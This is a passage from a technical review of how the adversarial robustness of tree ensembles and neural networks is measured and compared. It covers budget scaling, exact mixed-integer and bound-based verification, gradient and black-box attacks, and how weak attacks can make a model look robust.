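Applying the same ε to a network's scaled inputs and to the raw inputs of trees can make the trees look almost immune, as with the transaction amounts earlier, but it can also make them look less robust by comparison. For a debt ratio between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 0.02 against a network with z-scored inputs and 0.1 against the trees. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) warn in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* that a uniform ε can mislead on tabular data, especially for trees, because their training data may not be normalised.

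Defining the budget on the original data avoids both errors. One sets a limit bj for each feature and treats each model's scaler as its first layer. A network that expects scaled inputs then has a limit of bj / sj on each of them. If the attacker may change the income by 9,000, the limits are as follows:

| Model | Limit on the model's own input |
|---|---|
| Forest trained on raw values | 9,000 |
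| Network trained on z-scores | 0.3 |
| Network trained on min-max scaled values | 0.009 |

The three limits describe the same set of applications. A common scaled space works as well as raw units if every model uses it for the budget. A forest trained on z-scores would give the same result as the one in the table, because linear scaling doesn't change its predictions.

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for images made from financial data, always defines the L∞ budget on raw pixel values between 0 and 1. If a model takes standardised inputs, it converts both the budget and the limits of the valid range. For example, if a pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a raw budget of 0.02 becomes 0.08, and the valid range from 0 to 1 becomes −2 to 2. An iterative attack also needs step sizes that suit the converted budget, since steps that are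 too small can make a model look more robust than it is.

Several papers on robust training allow a separate limit for each feature. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) scales features to between 0 and 1 for simplicity, but notes that separate limits ε1, …, εd make this unnecessary. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) has separate limits for increases and decreases, which would suit a feature that an attacker can raise more easily than lower. Its experiments use only a uniform ε, however.

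For other norms, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, write the budget as ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω has the values 1/sj on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the budget of a linear scaler. They also use matrices that account for correlations between features, and others that allow larger changes to features that matter more to the prediction. They use these budgets to train better networks, but in a comparison, the weights in Ω should not come from one of the models being compared. Erdemir and colleagues derive some of their weights from Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a trained model's output. A budget based on the network's Shapley values would concentrate the attack on the features the network relies on most.

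The scaler also has to stay fixed during the test. If every income in a batch of attacked records had risen by 9,000, recalculating the mean from that batch would make z-scoring subtract the whole change. Using the wrong scaler causes errors even without an attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) found that an earlier evaluation had scaled the inputs of two motion-estimation networks to between −1 and 1, although their developers had trained them with a different scaling. Correcting this considerably lowered the networks' errors both with and without the attack. One of the networks was still vulnerable, as the earlier evaluation had concluded, but the wrong scaling had caused some of the error originally reported.

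Researchers can isolate the effect of scaling on learning by training the same network once on min-max scaled values and once on z-scores, then attacking both versions within the same limits in raw feature units. Any difference in robustness beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the functions the networks learned.

### Outliers and non-linear scales

A single outlier can determine the attacker's budget for a feature under min-max scaling. Suppose the incomes of 10,000 people start at 0, with a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 30,000, and the two highest are 1,000,000 and 300,000. Removing the highest earner reduces the range by 70% but the standard deviation by only about 5%. An ε of 0.1 after min-max scaling would allow a change of 100,000 with this person in the data and 30,000 without. The interquartile range would hardly change, but scaling by it can leave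 the attacker no budget for some features. This would happen with the number of bankruptcies if more than three quarters of the people had never been bankrupt, because the interquartile range would be zero.

After a logarithmic transform, the budget limits the percentage change. If z = ln x and ε = 0.1, the attacker can multiply x by anything from e^−0.1 to e^0.1, lowering it by up to 9.5% or raising it by up to 10.5%. An income of 30,000 can fall by 2,855 or rise by 3,155, and for an income of 300,000 both amounts are ten times as large. A percentage limit seems more plausible for incomes than a fixed amount, but it no longer fits the formula |δj| ≤ ε · sj, because the largest allowed change in x depends on x.

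A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank, expressed as the share F(x) of the training values that are no larger. Castiglione and colleagues use this for the budget and let the attacker move feature j anywhere between

F⁻¹(F(xj) − ε) and F⁻¹(F(xj) + ε)

When incomes are scaled by rank, ε = 0.1 lets someone with a median income move to any income between the 40th and the 60th percentile. The permitted set is the same whether the data record incomes or their logarithms, because taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks, so this choice can't reverse the ranking of the models. In the upper tail, however, the same ε permits very large changes in income. Someone at the 92nd percentile could move up to the largest income in the data, which is 1,000,000 in the example above. Ranks also measure how common a value is, not how hard it is to fake, so known limits on the attacker are still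 preferable.

### Features that are whole numbers

Scaling can hide the fact that a feature only takes whole numbers. If the number of dependants runs from 0 to 10, an ε of 0.06 after min-max scaling allows a change of 0.6, which is too small to reach another whole number. An attack that ignores this can still turn 1 dependant into 1.6 and cross a tree's threshold at 1.5, which can distort the comparison just as the impossible card types did. Rounding afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because rounding 1.6 to 2 makes the total change 1, which exceeds the budget.

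Two tree models that treat every real record identically can get very different robustness scores if their thresholds differ. For whole-number inputs, x > 1 and x > 1.5 are the same rule. But if the attacker may use fractions, a record with x = 1 can cross the first threshold with a change of 0.001, while crossing the second requires a change of more than 0.5.

This could affect the phishing experiment by Rajhans and Khawarev, who describe its 48 features as binary or ternary but also mention some that take a wide range of values. They do not require altered records to be valid. A feature with the values 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their largest budget allows a change of at most 0.15. That change cannot turn a 0 into a 1 or cross a midpoint threshold at 0.5, but it can cross a threshold at an observed value. Their most effective attack did far more damage to XGBoost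 than to the random forest on these data. If the two programs place thresholds as the R packages did in 2016, some of that damage may come from fractional values that no real web page could produce. Repeating the attack with only valid values would show whether it does.

Images have the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues note that tree ensembles trained on images often have many identical thresholds, because brightness takes only whole values from 0 to 255 before scaling. For their boosted model of handwritten digits, the smallest successful L∞ change averaged 0.014, or about 3.6 brightness steps. Allowing only whole steps would usually raise such a distance by less than one step, but that could still be a noticeable share of the total.

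## How robustness is computed for trees and for networks

Computing minimal adversarial distances, which average 0.014 for the boosted digit model, is a search problem that requires different methods for trees and networks. Some methods find the exact distance, while others give only an upper or lower bound.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an attack on one test input finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.08. The minimal adversarial distance is then at most 0.08, but a better attack might find a closer example. If a proof rules out every adversarial example within 0.03, the minimal distance is more than 0.03. An exact method finds the nearest adversarial example and proves that no closer one exists, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

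An input may still be vulnerable when an attack on it fails, and it may still be robust when a proof of its robustness fails. Suppose a model classifies all of 1,000 test inputs correctly. At a given perturbation budget, an attack fools it on 400 of them, and a proof succeeds for 450 others. The remaining 150 are undecided, so the model's robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. A second model with a range of 50% to 55% could be more or less robust than the first.

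A comparison can mislead if it uses exact distances for one model family and distances found by an attack for the other. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact distances for their forest and boosted trees but used a gradient-based attack on their neural network. The network's distances may therefore be too large, which would make it look more robust than it is.

### The mixed-integer program for trees

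Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the nearest adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The earlier model of three one-split trees, with the input (0.50, 0.40), illustrates the method.

The program has one split variable for each distinct threshold. It equals 1 if the altered input lies below the threshold and 0 otherwise:

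- p = 1 if x1 < 0.45
- s = 1 if x1 < 0.30
- q = 1 if x2 < 0.35

An input below 0.30 is also below 0.45, so the program needs the constraint s ≤ p. Without it, the solver could set s = 1 and p = 0, which no input can satisfy. In general, the split variables for one feature must never decrease as the threshold increases.

Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the altered input ends there. In a one-split tree, the leaf variables follow directly from the split: they are p and 1 − p for the tree that splits at 0.45. A deeper tree needs more constraints. Its leaf variables must add up to 1, and the split variable at the root must equal the sum of the leaf variables on the root's "below" side. At every lower node the program requires

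sum of leaves on the "below" side ≤ split variable ≤ 1 − sum of leaves on the other side

These are inequalities because the input may never reach that node, in which case all the leaf variables under it are zero.

The score is the sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable. For the example it simplifies to 2.5 − 2p − 2q − s. The original label is +1, so an adversarial example needs a score of zero or less:

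2p + 2q + s ≥ 2.5

The objective is the size of the change. Crossing 0.45 costs 0.05, going on to 0.30 costs another 0.15, and crossing 0.35 on the other feature costs 0.05. For L1, the program therefore minimises

0.05p + 0.15s + 0.05q

For L2 it uses squared distances in the same way. For L∞ it adds a variable b that must be at least as large as the change in each feature, and minimises b.

The solver uses branch and bound. It starts by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. The smallest L1 distance is then 0.0625, at p = 0.25, q = 1 and s = 0. This isn't a valid solution, because p must be 0 or 1, but the true minimum can't be lower than 0.0625. The solver then tries p = 0 and p = 1 separately. With p = 0, s must also be 0, and the score can't fall below 0.5, so there is no solution. With p = 1 and q = 1, the constraint holds at a distance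 of 0.10, which gives a real adversarial example. With p = 1 and q = 0, the distance is at least 0.125, so the solver can discard that branch. This proves that the minimal L1 distance is 0.10.

A solver stopped early still gives a lower bound on the distance from its unfinished branches, and an upper bound if it has found an adversarial example. Computing robust accuracy at a single budget ε only requires knowing whether an adversarial example exists within ε, so Andriushchenko and Hein changed the program to check for one instead of computing the distance.

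The program can also include rules about valid records. If K columns encode one categorical field, exactly one of them must be 1. Each column has a split variable that equals 1 if the column is below 0.5, so the rule is that these variables add up to K − 1. This excludes, for example, a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

### Why the problem is hard

The program grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but solving it can take very long. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete, even with no limit on its distance. One can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

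Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which the task is to decide whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses of the form "A or not B or C". The proof turns each variable into a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5, and each clause into a tree of depth 3. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. With 13 clauses, for example, that path ends in a leaf with value −13, and every other leaf has value 1. The score is then 13 if all the clauses are true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. A method that always finds an input with a positive score when one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT.

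The same construction works for networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. One part of the network evaluates the clauses, and the other rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden units.

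These results concern the worst case, and trained models are often easier to analyze. Zhang and colleagues ran the mixed-integer program on normally trained boosted models under L∞. It took an average of 0.013 seconds per input for a breast-cancer model with 4 trees and 52 minutes for a model of particle collisions with 300 trees. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted model on adversarial examples, and the solver had not finished on this model after a day. They instead used the best adversarial example it found within an hour, which gives only an upper bound on robustness.

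### Exact answers and bounds for trees

Andriushchenko and Hein give a fast, exact method for L∞ when every tree is a decision stump, meaning it has a single split. Each stump depends on one feature, and an L∞ budget limits each feature separately. They therefore group the stumps by feature, find the lowest total each group can reach within the budget, and add these minima to get the lowest score the attacker can achieve.

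In the example with ε = 0.06, x1 can fall to 0.44. This changes the first tree's output from +1 to −1 but leaves the third tree's at +0.5, so the minimum for x1 is −0.5. The minimum for x2 is −1, which makes the total −1.5, so the model is not robust at this input. With ε = 0.04, neither feature can cross a threshold, so the total stays at 2.5 and the model is robust.

For T stumps, the method takes O(T log T) time per input, mostly to sort the thresholds. It doesn't apply to L1 or L2, where the features share one perturbation budget.

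Deeper trees use several features each, so one can't group them this way. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the lowest leaf value that each tree can reach within the budget and add these up:

lowest possible score ≥ Σ (lowest reachable leaf value in tree t)

If the sum is positive, the model is robust at that input. The method checks each leaf only once. However, the sum can underestimate robustness because it takes each tree's worst case separately, and these may occur at different altered inputs.

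Suppose a boosted model has a constant of 0.5 and two trees. The first tree outputs −1 if x1 < 0.45 and +1 otherwise. The second outputs −1 if x1 ≥ 0.55 and +1 otherwise. At x1 = 0.50 with a budget of 0.10, each tree can reach −1, so adding their separate minimums to the constant gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. But x1 can't be below 0.45 and at least 0.55 at once, so the lowest score any input within the budget can reach is 0.5. The model is therefore robust at this input, although the bound is too loose to prove it.

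Andriushchenko and Hein compared this bound with the exact robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy, on eight datasets. For normally trained boosted trees of depth 4, the bound was between 0.1 and 10.4 percentage points too high. The largest gap was on telling the digits 2 and 6 apart, where the bound was 100% and the exact error was 89.6%. For trees trained to keep the bound low, it was never more than 0.5 points too high. Comparing certified accuracies can therefore overstate the difference between a robustly trained model and a normally trained one.

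Checking which leaves are compatible can tighten the bound. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) represents each leaf as a point in a graph and links two leaves from different trees if some input within the budget reaches both. If we choose one leaf from each tree, a single input within the budget can reach them all exactly when every two of them are linked. Checking pairs is enough because each leaf's region is a box, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point.

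Checking all such choices gives the exact answer. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, this takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time, which is manageable only with few trees or few features. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) also describes a faster merge procedure, which combines the trees in small groups, keeps only compatible leaves within each group, and adds up the groups' minima. Merging the two trees in the example above would remove the impossible combination and prove the model robust.

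Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of lower bound with the exact distance and the result of their own attack. The table shows average L∞ distances for four normally trained boosted models, with the time per input in brackets. They averaged the exact results for the three larger models over 50 test inputs because of the long running times, and most of the other results over 500.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact distance | Attack |
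|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.220 (0.002 s) | 0.222 (0.013 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 (9.4 s) | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.24 s) |
| Forest cover type | 0.021 (4.2 s) | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.002 (13 s) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) |

The lower bound is much weaker for L1. For the digit model it averaged 0.013, while the exact distance was 0.207, about 16 times as large. A proof method that works well under one norm may therefore give loose bounds under another.

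### The leaf-tuple attack

The attack in the table's last column, by Zhang and colleagues, searches over leaves instead of input values. It describes each input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the input reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same tuple get the same score, so the attack only has to check the one nearest to the original input.

The attack starts from an input that the model labels differently from the original. At each step it searches the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, keeps those that still give the wrong label, and moves to the one nearest the original input. It stops when none of them is closer than the current tuple.

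In the three-tree example, suppose the attack starts at (0.20, 0.10), where the trees output −1, −1 and −0.5. The nearest point with this tuple is just below (0.30, 0.35), at an L∞ distance of 0.20. If the attack switches the third tree to its +0.5 leaf, the score becomes −1.5, which still gives the wrong label. x1 can then rise to just below 0.45, which reduces the distance to 0.05, the exact minimum.

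The attack can get stuck from a different starting point. At (0.20, 0.40) the trees output −1, +1 and −0.5, and the nearest point with that tuple is again 0.20 away. Switching the third tree gives a score of 0.5 and so the correct label, and switching the second doesn't bring the input any closer. Switching the first is impossible, because x1 can't be both below 0.30 and above 0.45. The attack would return 0.20, four times the true distance. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues start from 20 random adversarial examples, keep the best result, and try small random changes when the search stalls.

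The search is fast because only some trees matter at each step. Switching a tree's leaf can help only if that leaf keeps the altered input from moving closer to the original. For the digit model, the attack checked an average of about 368 tuples per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a single prediction, because the attack can update the score from the one leaf that changed.

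For L0, Kantchelian and colleagues had already built a fast attack that repeatedly changes the one feature that moves the score most. It goes through each tree once and records which leaves a change to a single feature can reach, so it doesn't have to rerun the model for every candidate value.

### What changes between a forest and a boosted model

All these methods require a score that is a sum of leaf values and whose sign determines the label. A boosted model already has this form. A forest that averages probabilities can be put in this form by subtracting 0.5 from the probability in each leaf, and a forest that counts votes by giving each leaf the value +1 or −1. The thresholds are the same in both cases, but the two rules can produce different labels, so the nearest adversarial example may also differ.

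Computation time can also differ greatly between forests and boosted models. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) tuned an XGBoost model and a random forest on each of ten datasets and tried to attack 10,000 test inputs per model. The mixed-integer program took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per XGBoost model, but reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten forests.

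Forests are not always harder to analyse than boosted models. On HIGGS, Zhang and colleagues found that the exact method took an average of 21 seconds per input for a forest and 52 minutes for a boosted model, each with 300 trees of depth 8. Tree depth may explain much of the disagreement with Cascioli and colleagues, who tuned the two families separately and found, in a further test on handwritten digits, that deeper trees took longer to search. Tuned forests usually have deeper trees than boosted models. With a fixed time limit, more inputs may remain undecided for one model than for the other, so a comparison should report both bounds for each.

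Cascioli and colleagues also tested Veritas, an approximate search that picks compatible leaves one after another, using an estimate of the score they can lead to. It took 6 seconds to 12 minutes for the XGBoost models and 1 minute to 3 hours for the forests. Veritas looked for the most confident wrong prediction within a fixed budget, so any adversarial example it finds shows that the model is not robust at that budget, but that example may be far from the nearest one.

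Adversarial examples for one model tend to change the same few features, so a faster version of both methods fixes all other features and removes the branches that the input can then no longer reach. Any adversarial example for the smaller model also works on the full one. If the search finds nothing, the full model may still have an adversarial example, so the full search has to run as well. Skipping the full search would have missed an average of 6.4% of the adversarial examples.

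### Gradient attacks on networks

The standard attack on networks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original input or a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

x ← Π(x + γ · sign(∇loss(x)))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient ∇loss, so each feature moves by the step size γ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any feature that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. This version is for the L∞ norm, and other norms use a different step and projection.

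For the earlier network, f(x) = 10(x1 − 0.45) + 10(x2 − 0.35), suppose ε = 0.06 and γ = 0.02. The score starts at 1 and the attack lowers both features at every step:

| Step | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.40) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.38) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.46, 0.36) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.34) | −0.2 |

This network is a single linear piece, so its gradient never changes. In a larger network the gradient changes from piece to piece, and the attack can end at a point where no small step helps even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the budget. Restarting the attack from other random points makes this less likely. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designers used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts per image to remove the images for which PGD could find an adversarial example. This takes up to 100,000 gradient computations per image, and a failed attack still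 doesn't prove that the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

PGD's results also depend on its step size and loss function. AutoAttack, a package that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, reduces this dependence by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail.

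AutoAttack has two limits that matter for tabular tasks. One of its losses compares the highest class score with the third-highest, so the standard package needs adjusting for two-class tasks such as fraud detection. Three of its four attacks also need gradients, which tree ensembles don't provide in a usable form, so running AutoAttack on trees amounts to running Square Attack alone.

### Proofs for networks

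Proving that a network is robust starts with computing the range of values each unit can take. The example network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 10x1 + 10x2), and the score f = h − 8. With a budget of 0.04, x1 lies between 0.46 and 0.54 and x2 between 0.36 and 0.44. Then h lies between 8.2 and 9.8, so the score is at least 0.2 and no adversarial example exists within the budget.

Verification is harder when a unit's input z can be either negative or positive, because the ReLU then bends within the range. If z runs from −1 to 3, a verifier can replace the unit's exact output with two straight-line bounds, the upper one being 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 this upper bound is 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such errors add up from layer to layer, so the final lower bound on the score may be negative even if the network is robust.

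A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, then splits the problem into one case where z is negative and the unit outputs 0, and another where z is positive and the unit outputs z. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example. With k undecided units, there can be up to 2^k cases. This is the same branch-and-bound method as for trees, except that it branches on units instead of thresholds.

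The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, works in this way. It also adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and for smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer program. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 sets of test problems for the competing tools, including these four:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
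| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |

The tools do not solve every problem on the list. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformer benchmark uses shallow, narrow models because transformers are hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the allowed change is one brightness step, or 1/255. VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may do better.

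Networks for tabular data are often much smaller than image models. The sentence classifier has 30 input features and one hidden layer of 128 units, similar in size to a modest network for credit or fraud data. When comparing networks of this size with trees, it is reasonable to aim for exact answers for both.

A verifier running out of time doesn't show that the network is fragile. One set of problems in the competition includes networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function in a form that is harder to verify, so a verifier may prove less about them even though their robustness is unchanged. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with hidden adversarial examples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

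### Attacks that run on every family

Black-box attacks need only a model's outputs, so the same program can attack a forest, a boosted model and a network. The attacks differ in how they choose the next input to try.

ZOO estimates the gradient from differences in the score. For each feature it compares the scores slightly above and slightly below the current value:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

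With h = 0.0001, this gives the correct slope of 10 for each feature of the example network. For the tree model it gives 0, because both inputs lie in the same box. With h = 0.1, the two inputs compared for x1 lie on opposite sides of the threshold at 0.45, and the estimate for the trees is (2.5 − 0.5)/0.2 = 10. Whether ZOO works on a tree ensemble therefore depends heavily on h.

Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that bring the score closer to a wrong label. On images, it moves square patches of pixels to the edge of the budget. For records, which have no patches, the Cube attack that Andriushchenko and Hein designed for trees changes random groups of features instead. In the example with ε = 0.06, lowering x1 to 0.44 reduces the tree model's score from 2.5 to 0.5, so the attack keeps the change. Lowering x2 to 0.34 then brings the score to −1.5 and flips the label.

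HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. It starts from an input with the wrong label and moves in a straight line towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it tests many small random changes and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct label. It takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary along a line towards the original, and repeats. According to Zhang and colleagues, it makes between 100 and 632 queries per round. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat walls and corners, and HopSkipJump can get stuck there because reaching a closer adversarial example may require first moving further from the original. The same number of queries may therefore give a looser bound for trees than for a network.

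The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) is for tabular records that must follow rules. It first runs a fast gradient attack, a version of PGD that repairs the record after each step, for example by recalculating a loan's instalment. If that fails, CAA runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that come closer to fooling the model, stay near the original and break fewer rules.

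The gradient half of CAA can't be applied directly to trees, but MOEVA can. One can also run the gradient half on a network trained for the same task and test the resulting records on the trees. Any record that fools the trees is an adversarial example, wherever it came from, but if none do, that is only weak evidence that the trees are robust.

### Glitches

Minimal adversarial distance doesn't capture whether a model's score behaves sensibly between two nearby inputs. Chandra and colleagues measure this with what they call glitches, such as the sudden dip in the predicted likelihood of cancer described earlier. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature, x⁻ < x < x⁺, where the score falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is

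min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

For example, if the score is 0.7 at 0.500, 0.3 at 0.505 and 0.6 at 0.510, the jumps are 0.4 and 0.3, and the magnitude is 0.3/0.01 = 30. In a model with a Lipschitz constant L, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2. But a model without glitches can still have a large Lipschitz constant, because a score that only rises has no glitches, even if it rises so steeply that tiny changes flip the label.

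Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than 4. Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with an extended version of the mixed-integer program, which has three copies of the variables, one for each input. It can search the entire input space, whereas an attack needs a test input to start from. They looked for the largest glitch in each of 15 models with a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The search finished for ten of them, taking between 0.013 seconds and 74 minutes. With features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the largest glitches found had magnitudes between 0.001 and 2.66.

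Glitches and adversarial examples are not interchangeable. Chandra and colleagues found 2,352 robustness violations but no glitches near the test inputs of one model, and 125 violations and 72 glitches near those of another. They report results only for tree ensembles, so their measurements can't show whether networks have fewer or smaller glitches than tree ensembles.

### Methods and their costs

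In the table, T is the number of trees, l is the number of leaves per tree, and k is the number of undecided ReLU units. The times for trees are averages per test input under L∞ for the normally trained models of Zhang and colleagues, who used 20 processor threads.

| Model | Attack (upper bound on the distance) | Proof (lower bound) | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted one-split trees | Leaf-tuple or black-box attack, rarely needed for L∞ | Not needed for L∞ | Sorting thresholds, O(T log T) per input, L∞ only |
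| Boosted deeper trees | Leaf-tuple attack, 0.001 to 0.4 s | Per-tree bound, O(T·l); merging trees, 0.002 to 13 s | Mixed-integer program, 0.01 s to 52 min |
| Random forest | Leaf-tuple attack, 0.001 to 0.08 s | Same bounds as for boosted trees, slower with deep trees | Mixed-integer program, 0.008 to 72 s with depth up to 8, often far longer for tuned forests |
| ReLU network | PGD or AutoAttack, one gradient computation per PGD step | Ranges or straight-line limits for each unit, from about two predictions' worth of work upwards | Branch and bound or mixed-integer program, up to 2^k cases |

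## Weak or mismatched attacks that make a model look robust

Researchers often compare model families by attacking each one and counting how often the attack fails. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The attack failed more often on model A than on model B.
2. The attack was as good at finding adversarial examples for A as for B.
3. Therefore A is more robust than B.

The conclusion would follow if both premises held, but most experiments only show that the attack failed more often. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because it missed one, so

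measured accuracy = robust accuracy + share of inputs where the attack missed an adversarial example

For example, model A might have a true robust accuracy of 50% and model B 60%. If the attack misses adversarial examples on 30% of all inputs for A and 5% for B, the measured robust accuracies are 80% and 65%. A then appears 15 points more robust than B when it is actually 10 points less robust.

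This mistake is easy to make with tree ensembles because their gradient is zero inside every box. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) describes an intrusion detector built from several kinds of model, and gives as an advantage of adding boosted trees that gradient-based attack directions are largely uninformative against them. That is true, but it doesn't move the nearest adversarial example any further away. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same problem in defences for neural networks under the name gradient masking. A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples, and trees have this property even though nobody intended it as a defence.

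### How far attacks overshoot

Exact distances show how much an attack overestimates the smallest change that alters a model's prediction. For the boosted model of handwritten digits discussed above, Zhang and colleagues compared the exact L∞ distance with the results of four attacks, including SignOPT, which, like HopSkipJump, uses only predicted labels. The last four columns of the table show what one would conclude from each method about an input for which it found exactly its average distance.

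| Method | Average distance | Multiple of exact distance | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.014 | 1 | not robust | not robust | not robust | not robust |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 2.1 | robust | not robust | not robust | not robust |
| Cube | 0.056 | 4.0 | robust | robust | not robust | not robust |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 8.4 | robust | robust | robust | not robust |
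| SignOPT | 0.195 | 13.9 | robust | robust | robust | robust |

At ε = 0.05, three of the four attacks would make this input look robust, even though a change smaller than ε/3 flips its label. In a real test set, the distances vary between inputs, so the measured accuracy would fall gradually as ε grows. The multiples are approximate because the averages cover different numbers of inputs.

How far an attack overshoots depends on the model, so dividing its distances by a fixed factor doesn't correct them. On a robustly trained model of the same digits, SignOPT overshot by a factor of only 1.9, HopSkipJump by 1.4 and the other two by about 1.1. Robust training increased the exact average distance by a factor of about 19, from 0.014 to 0.270, but the average distance SignOPT found increased by a factor of only 2.6, from 0.195 to 0.513. A weak attack can therefore make robust training look much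 less effective than it is.

The ranking of the attacks also changes. On the breast-cancer model, Cube was the worst of the four, at 2.4 times the exact distance, while SignOPT and HopSkipJump came within 20% of the exact distance. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is the strongest against every model, because each relies on different assumptions about its target.

Even running the same attack on both models can put them in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues used Cube on boosted models and random forests for two image tasks, telling the digits 2 and 6 apart and recognising items of clothing:

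| Task | Model | Cube | Exact distance | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | Boosted trees | 0.143 | 0.065 | 2.2 times |
| Digits 2 and 6 | Random forest | 0.135 | 0.121 | 1.1 times |
| Clothing | Boosted trees | 0.038 | 0.013 | 2.9 times |
| Clothing | Random forest | 0.036 | 0.032 | 1.1 times |

Judged by the distances Cube found, the boosted model is slightly more robust on both tasks. Judged by the exact distances, the forest is about twice as robust on the digits and two and a half times as robust on the clothing. The averages come from different numbers of test inputs, from 50 to 500, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Cube's distances were close to the true minimum for the forests and far above it for the boosted models.

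### Three attacks on four security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarey trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Records used | Features | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 10,000 | 48 | 200 trees, depth up to 12 | 200 trees, depth up to 6 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | 82,332 | 43 | 200 trees, depth up to 12 | 200 trees, depth up to 6 |
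| NF-ToN-IoT (traffic of connected devices) | 40,000 | 10 | 100 trees, depth up to 8 | 100 trees, depth up to 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 20,000 | 83 | 100 trees, depth up to 8 | 100 trees, depth up to 5 |

The tests ran ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack against every model at ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. For each record and budget, ZOO made 20(d + 1) queries, where d is the number of features (980 queries on the phishing data), and Square Attack made 150. HopSkipJump ran for 8 rounds with 20 random samples in each. ZOO and Square Attack were tested on 300 records, and HopSkipJump on 120 because it is slower. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the range of budgets, so they are higher than the accuracy at the largest budget.

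| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
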